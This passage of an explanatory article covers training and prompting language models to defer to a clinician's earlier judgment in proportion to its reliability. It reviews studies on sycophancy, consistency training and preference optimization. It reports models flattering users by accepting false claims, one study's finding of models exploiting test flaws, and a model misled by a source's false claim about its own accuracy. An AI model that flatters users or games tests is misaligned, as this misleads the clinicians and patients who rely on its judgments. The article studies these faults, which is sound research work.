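The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because only one of the studies tried its prompts on new cases. The rewording was the best of the first four methods that Liu and Gao compared, and the best of several results is usually partly luck. Its 18-point gain looked convincing even after a correction for the number of comparisons, but it shrank to 7 or 8 points on new functions. False assurances also did less harm on those functions, so there was less for any remedy to undo. Luck is a less likely explanation for the results of Lopez and colleagues, who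 reported all three of their prompts rather than only the best and found broadly similar results in three models. But they used the same 61 cases throughout, so their prompts have not been tested on new cases, a test that the rewording failed.

For a hospital or software company, a prompt is easy enough to be worth trying, but it needs testing on cases that nobody used to choose it. The test should include both correct and wrong judgments. A separate check is better when the judgment makes a specific claim and the model can read the evidence for it. It would help little with a bare judgment such as "likely viral", because no single line of the record can confirm or refute that.

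### Reporting a disagreement

An answer that takes an earlier judgment into account should state the model's own view, the earlier view and the reason they differ. For the emergency note, the assistant could say that the findings alone make a bacterial infection about 80% likely, mainly because of the high white-cell count. It could add that the physician wrote "likely viral", that including this opinion lowers the estimate to about 63%, and that the note doesn't show whether the physician had seen the count. A colleague with their own opinion can combine it with the 80%, while one who only wants the best overall estimate can use the 63%.

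What the reader should do next depends on the reason for the disagreement. If the physician wrote the note before the count came back, somebody should show them the count. If the physician knew about the count and still thought the infection was viral, they probably had a good reason, perhaps something they saw in the patient, and their opinion deserves more weight. If both had the same information and read it differently, a third person could look at the findings without seeing either conclusion. When the record doesn't show which of these happened, the assistant should say that it doesn't know and suggest asking the physician. Inventing an explanation would be worse than giving none, because the reader might then discount a sound opinion.

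The software should take the model's own view from the saved first answer. Asking the model afterwards what it would have thought without the physician's conclusion is much less reliable, since models often fail to mention a suggestion that has influenced them. If there was no separate first answer, the reply should say that the model had already read the physician's conclusion. This matters just as much when the model and the physician agree, because the physician may otherwise mistake the agreement for an independent second opinion.

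Everett and colleagues suggest that future systems should also share well-calibrated confidence estimates, so that a summary can account for how sure the clinician and the AI each are. Even a rough percentage from the clinician would be more useful than "likely viral".

If the assistant's reply goes into the patient's record, these labels should go with it, so that later readers don't count the first physician's view twice.

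## Training a model to defer in proportion

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it responds differently to the same note, whereas changing the prompt or the order of the calls leaves the model unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards them. In preference optimization, training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), measures these changes in probability against the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far from it.

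In a preference pair for the emergency note, "probably bacterial" might be ranked above "viral". From this pair alone, the model could learn that white-cell counts matter, that physicians are often wrong, or just that "bacterial" is a good word to use. What it learns depends on which of these rules also fits the other pairs.

### Early training against sycophancy

The first attempts taught models to ignore the user's opinion. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. Each prompt came from an invented professor who agreed or disagreed with the claim, and the target answer depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers left out the claims that each model had misclassified when the prompt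 didn't include the professor's opinion. If a model can't classify a claim correctly without the opinion, training on that claim can't teach it that the truth is independent of the opinion, and may teach it to answer at random.

They then tested the models on false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, with and without a user who claimed to be a professor of mathematics and agreed with the sum. Before the training, Google's Flan-PaLM models rejected most of these sums when no user gave an opinion, but accepted them when the user agreed. Afterwards, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them in both cases. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with every false sum.

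The professors' opinions were unrelated to the truth, so their likelihood ratio was 1. Training the model to ignore them was correct for those data, but it would be a mistake to ignore a physician who is right 90% of the time.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models in both directions. Two small models debated trivia questions, and at each turn they produced several alternative replies, so that every debate branched like a tree. The researchers scored each reply by how many correct answers it and its later branches contained. Pairs of replies to the same message then served for preference optimization, with equal numbers of pairs that favoured resisting and accepting. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results on new debates were:

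| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist made it nearly impossible to correct. The training also didn't help it keep right answers, perhaps because some runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The same training did help two smaller models keep right answers, but it cut their acceptance of corrections by about two thirds.

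The researchers also studied what made Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model with the balanced training, change its answer. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative alone predicted 96% of its decisions. How confident each speaker sounded made no clear difference. The model had learned to compare the answers' plausibility, which works well for trivia because a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce. It works less well when a physician hears that all the patient's flatmates have influenza and writes "likely viral" without recording the reason in the note. The diagnosis may look implausible to the model because that reason is missing.

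### Training for the same answer with and without a suggestion

Another approach, consistency training, teaches a model to respond as it would have without the user's suggestion. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) tested one version that trains on the model's written answers and another that trains on its internal activity, and the two reduced sycophancy about equally well. The model's own answers serve as the targets, so nobody has to write new ones. However, a model that gives every suggestion zero weight would meet these targets perfectly.

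*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four such methods on two small models. All four reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. This was true even when the researchers compared correct and wrong suggestions on the same questions.

The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the very end in testing, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A model trained this way might therefore still follow "Likely viral", which is the last line of the emergency note. Training with suggestions at several positions made one method work at the end too, though it halved the benefit at the beginning in one of the models.

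Gupta and colleagues tried to make the training selective. In one version, they shifted the target answers towards the suggestion, as if it had a fixed probability of being right. In another, they used the correct answers to decide when the model should follow the suggestion. Both versions preserved more of the models' response to correct suggestions, but also more of their response to wrong ones. This is not very surprising, because nothing in the prompts indicated which suggestions to trust.

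Consistency training can also make models more sycophantic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that it did so consistently in the models tested, although it suppressed their exploitation of flaws in the test. The paper's explanation is that the training strengthens habits that are already consistent, such as agreeing with the user.

### Why the pairs must depend on reliability

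Yang and Yeung identify a more basic problem with training that only balances resisting and accepting. They distinguish between a person who merely insists, a reliable source, and a source that is right half the time on a question with two answers. When contradicted, the model should change its answer only for the reliable source.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the usual two kinds of pairs. The preferred answer was to keep the original answer when someone merely insisted, and to switch when a source gave testimony. It never depended on whether the testimony was reliable, so swapping which sources were reliable, with the same prompts and preferred answers, would have left the training exactly the same. "Follow testimony" therefore fitted the pairs as well as "follow reliable testimony".

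Yang and Yeung then varied how much the pairs that preferred switching counted in training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model did the right thing:

| Version of the model | Keeps its answer against insistence | Switches for a reliable source | Keeps its answer against an uninformative source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Untrained, with the rule in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
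| Switching pairs count for nothing | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Switching pairs count for half | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Switching pairs count double | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

As the model's switching for a reliable source rose from 0.00 to 0.97, its rejection of the uninformative source fell from 0.85 to 0.00. Changing the balance only made the model more or less willing to follow any testimony. The untrained model could partly tell the two sources apart, but this training removed that ability.

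The pattern resembles the link Shapira and colleagues found between following users and following experts. It may also help explain why *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* found that even training for resistance and updating together often improved one at the expense of the other. But that paper distinguishes feedback by whether it includes evidence, not by whether its source is reliable, so the cause could be different.

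### Stating the reliability and varying the confidence

As a remedy, Yang and Yeung built cases in which the right action depends on both the source's reliability and the model's own confidence. Each case has two possible answers and several independent clues with known reliabilities. One clue that is right 70% of the time justifies a confidence of 0.70, and a second such clue for the same answer raises it to 0.84. The researchers calculate this confidence from the clues and use it as p. The cases fall into groups with p near 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

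A source then asserts the opposite answer and states the probability r that it is right. The preferred response is to switch only when r exceeds p, the model's confidence in its own answer. A source with r = 0.75 should therefore overturn an answer held at 0.70, because confidence in that answer falls to 0.44. It should not overturn an answer held at 0.80, because confidence falls only to 0.57. The model can't succeed by memorising which reliabilities to trust. It also can't rely on its own confidence alone, because each confidence level appears with both weaker and stronger sources.

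The training used reliabilities of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, always written as decimals. It also included cases of mere insistence and sources described in words as reliable or unreliable. Yang and Yeung kept other reliabilities, including 0.75, for testing, along with percentages and phrases such as "3 of 4 cases". They trained the model three times with different random settings. Decision accuracy is the share of test cases in which the model switched or kept its answer as the rule requires:

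| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 |
| Untrained, with the rule in the prompt | 0.72 |
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 0.46 |
| Trained to imitate the preferred answers | 0.50 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.84 |
| Trained with another preference method | 0.86 |

If every combination of r and p appeared equally often, a model that never switched would score about 0.60. The untrained model scored barely higher, and the model trained by imitation did worse. After DPO, the model also did much better in the three original situations. It kept its answer in about 74% of cases when faced with mere insistence, always switched to the reliable source's answer, and always rejected the uninformative source's answer, at least when the wording was familiar from training.

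The more confident the model was, the more reliable a source had to be before the model switched, which is the right pattern. Averaged over the three runs, the reliability at which it switched was about 0.75 when p was near 0.6 and 0.89 when p was near 0.9. Accuracy was still 0.80 when the examples of switching and keeping came from different cases, so the improvement didn't require the same case to appear once with a reliable source and once with an uninformative one.

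Yang and Yeung conclude that preference optimization was necessary and imitation insufficient. Imitation may fall short because the two possible answers to a case are nearly identical apart from the choice. It trains the model to reproduce the whole answer, including its format, while preference optimization compares the two answers and so isolates the part that differs. But they kept the training settings fixed for this comparison, so imitation might work better with settings chosen for it.

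The trained model usually followed accuracy figures over prestige. When a "senior expert" had an audited accuracy of 50%, it correctly kept its answer 85% of the time, up from 44% before training. It was less willing to follow an anonymous commenter with an audited accuracy of 90%.

The method also worked in a second model family. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.60 to an average of 0.87 over three runs, although one run reached only 0.74. Yang and Yeung noticed that too many examples of keeping the answer pushed this model towards never switching. Qwen scored 0.86 on fresh cases that weren't used to develop the recipe, so its first result wasn't just luck.

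### What the trained model still gets wrong

Performance was much weaker on some new wordings and numbers. Accuracy was 0.81 when the source stated its reliability as a percentage but 0.43 when it used a phrase such as "3 of 4 cases". For reliabilities between those used in training, accuracy was 0.66, while a model that never switched would score about 0.63 if all combinations were equally common. These cases are the hardest because each new reliability is close to one or two of the confidence levels, but the result is poor evidence that the model can apply the rule precisely.

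Excess caution makes the problem worse. Yang and Yeung estimate that the model's reliability threshold for switching to a source's answer is typically about 0.1 too high. At p = 0.70, it would switch only when r reaches about 0.80, so it would wrongly keep its answer against the source with r = 0.75. In a hospital, the model would defer too little to a physician only when r exceeds p by less than about 0.1.

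A more serious fault is that the model accepts a source's claims about its own reliability. In the prestige test, the audited figure was part of the source's own message. In another test, an independent audit gave the source's true reliability and the source then claimed a different one. The model followed the audit in 25% of cases, compared with 46% before training, so training had made it easier to mislead with a false figure. Moving the audit closer to the final question raised the rate to 56%, but the model's decisions then had almost no connection with the source's reliability. Yang and Yeung suggest adding training cases in which audits and claims conflict.

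Guo and colleagues found that small models moved towards a source described as 0% accurate. Every source in Yang and Yeung's benchmark was right at least half the time, so the results don't show whether the training would prevent this. The benchmark also has no source that copied another. The two models are small, and the tasks are much simpler than a diagnosis with several candidates and an unknown number of useful clues.

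### The weight hidden in a reward

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model how much to trust a source, because the model's rewards depend on how often following that source gives the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained models this way to ignore claims such as "90% of people choose B". Each question had two options, and the claim named the right one exactly half the time. The model gained points for right answers and lost points for following a false claim, but got no extra points for agreeing with a true one.

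Qwen3-4B's accuracy when given false claims rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. Its accuracy on the validation questions without any claim also rose, from 66% to 81%, so part of the improvement probably came from answering questions better in general. The model still did well when the claim was correct, but mostly because it could find the answer itself. The researchers point out that a model would have reason to use a claim that predicted the right answer even weakly. They made the claims correct 50% of the time, so that the correct weight to give them was zero.

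In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built a reward with separate parts for resisting pressure and responding to evidence. They gave a model one of two texts supporting opposite conclusions, with or without an authority figure who insisted on one of those conclusions. The reward was highest when the answer followed the text and ignored the authority. Other parts of the reward discouraged vague answers and, in mathematics and physics, favoured correct ones.

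The separation partly worked. When the researchers removed the part of the reward for resisting pressure, Llama-3.1-8B's answers drifted about five times as far under pressure but followed the evidence almost as well as before. On a separate benchmark, training lowered the rate at which the same model went along with a suggested wrong answer from 71.5% to 55.0%. But the reward treats a doctor's explanation of how a drug acts as evidence, and a doctor's bare opinion as pressure that deserves no weight. A model that learned this reward perfectly would ignore a physician who had examined the patient and wrote only "likely viral", even though that opinion is evidence too.

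### Scoring sycophancy with Bayes' rule

A Bayesian score can measure a model's consistency even when the correct answer is unknown. In *BASIL* (2025), Atwell, Heydari and colleagues ask a model for the probability of an outcome, then for the probability of some evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't. They use these figures to calculate the probability the model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence. They compare this with the probability it does give, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a third party's opinion, and finally with the user's. The difference between the last two shows how much more the user's opinion influences the model than a third party's does.

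They also used the score for training. One method had Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, imitate its most consistent probabilities, and the other applied preference optimization, with the more consistent of two probabilities marked as better. The table shows how far opinions moved the model's log-odds when it gave a single direct estimate:

| Training | Effect of a third party's opinion | Extra effect when it is the user's | Total effect of the user's opinion |
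|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Imitation | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Preference pairs | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

Imitation nearly removed the user's extra influence, but largely because the model began to follow third parties. Comparing only the user's influence with a third party's would make imitation look much more successful than it was.

The target probability leaves out the opinion, so this training also aims for the model to give opinions zero weight. The score might suit clinical notes better if it treated the physician's opinion as the evidence. The model would then have to estimate how often physicians write "likely viral" for patients with a virus and for those with a bacterial infection, and update accordingly. Its answer would be consistent with those estimates, but the estimates could still be wrong, and correcting them would require data on outcomes.

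### Training only on bad advice

It would be convenient if a model could learn to judge advice from bad examples alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, tested this with step-by-step plans rather than verdicts. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct solutions in spite of misleading plans, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers, again with misleading plans. They tested it on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition:

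| Training | Right with no plan | Right with a good plan | Right with a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Imitation | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Imitation, then rewards | 73.3% | 80.0% | 56.7% |

Imitation protected the model from bad plans but took away the benefit of good ones. The rewards restored that benefit but removed some of the protection. The competition has only 30 questions, so a difference of 10 points is three answers. In an online shopping task with another model, imitation also reduced the benefit of good plans, from 10.4 points to 2.8, and the rewards did not restore it. The researchers note that a model that ignores every plan fits the imitation data as well as one that rejects only bad plans.

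### What training on real notes would need

Yang and Yeung leave open whether their method works when the model has to infer reliability from ordinary text instead of being told it. To try the method on clinical notes, a developer would first need old cases with established diagnoses, and an estimate from followed-up outcomes of how reliable each kind of source is on each kind of case. The developer would also need to measure the model's own confidence in each case with the physician's conclusion removed, and check it against the outcomes. With the artificial clues, that confidence was known automatically, but in a real case it depends on the model, so a new version of the model would need new measurements.

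The developer should choose the preferred answer in each training pair based on what was known at the time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model is 80% confident in one while a physician who is 90% reliable and has independent evidence gives the other. The physician will be right in 69% of such cases. If the developer marked whichever answer turned out to be correct as better, the other 31% of the pairs would teach the model to reject the physician's answer. With many cases, the model would still learn to defer, but with few it might learn from the exceptions. Yang and Yeung's rule marks switching to the physician's answer as better in every such case.

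Balancing the data is also risky if outcomes decide the preferred answer. Physicians who are right 90% of the time provide few examples of errors, so a developer might add more until half of the judgments in the training data are wrong. On questions with two answers, the model would then learn that physicians are no more accurate than chance. If the labels are based on r and p instead, the developer can safely add errors, as long as r still comes from the original, unbalanced records.

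The rule would need extending. When there are several possible diagnoses, the target should come from an error table, and when the physician and the model share evidence, it should come from the physician's reliability among patients with similar records. Pairs that reward only the final answer also do not train the model's confidence, although a fall in confidence from 0.80 to 0.63 can change which tests the patient needs. The data should therefore include target probabilities and judgments that agree with the model. They should also include copied notes, which deserve no additional weight, and judgments in different parts of the record, because consistency training had only a weak effect at positions it had not covered.

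The reliability figure should come from the hospital's records and appear in a part of the input that the note's author can't edit. Otherwise a model trained with Yang and Yeung's method might believe any note that claims to be 95% reliable. But a hospital that knows both r and p can calculate the combined probability without training the model. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) does something similar for a model that consults several advisers. It estimates each adviser's reliability, updates the estimate whenever someone verifies an answer, and uses it to decide whether consulting them is better than letting the model answer alone. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), models asked for an expert's answer even when the scoring rules made a correct expert answer worth less than their own wrong answer, which is a reason not to leave such decisions to an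 untrained model.

Training would be more useful where the software can't do the calculation, for example when the judgment is buried in a long letter or when the physician's reasons matter as much as the conclusion. The developer would then have to test the model on hospitals and physicians absent from the training data, with correct and wrong judgments at every level of reliability, and test it again after any later training. When Gupta and colleagues gave their models 125 further steps of ordinary instruction training, all of them followed wrong suggestions more often, including the original models that had never had consistency training.
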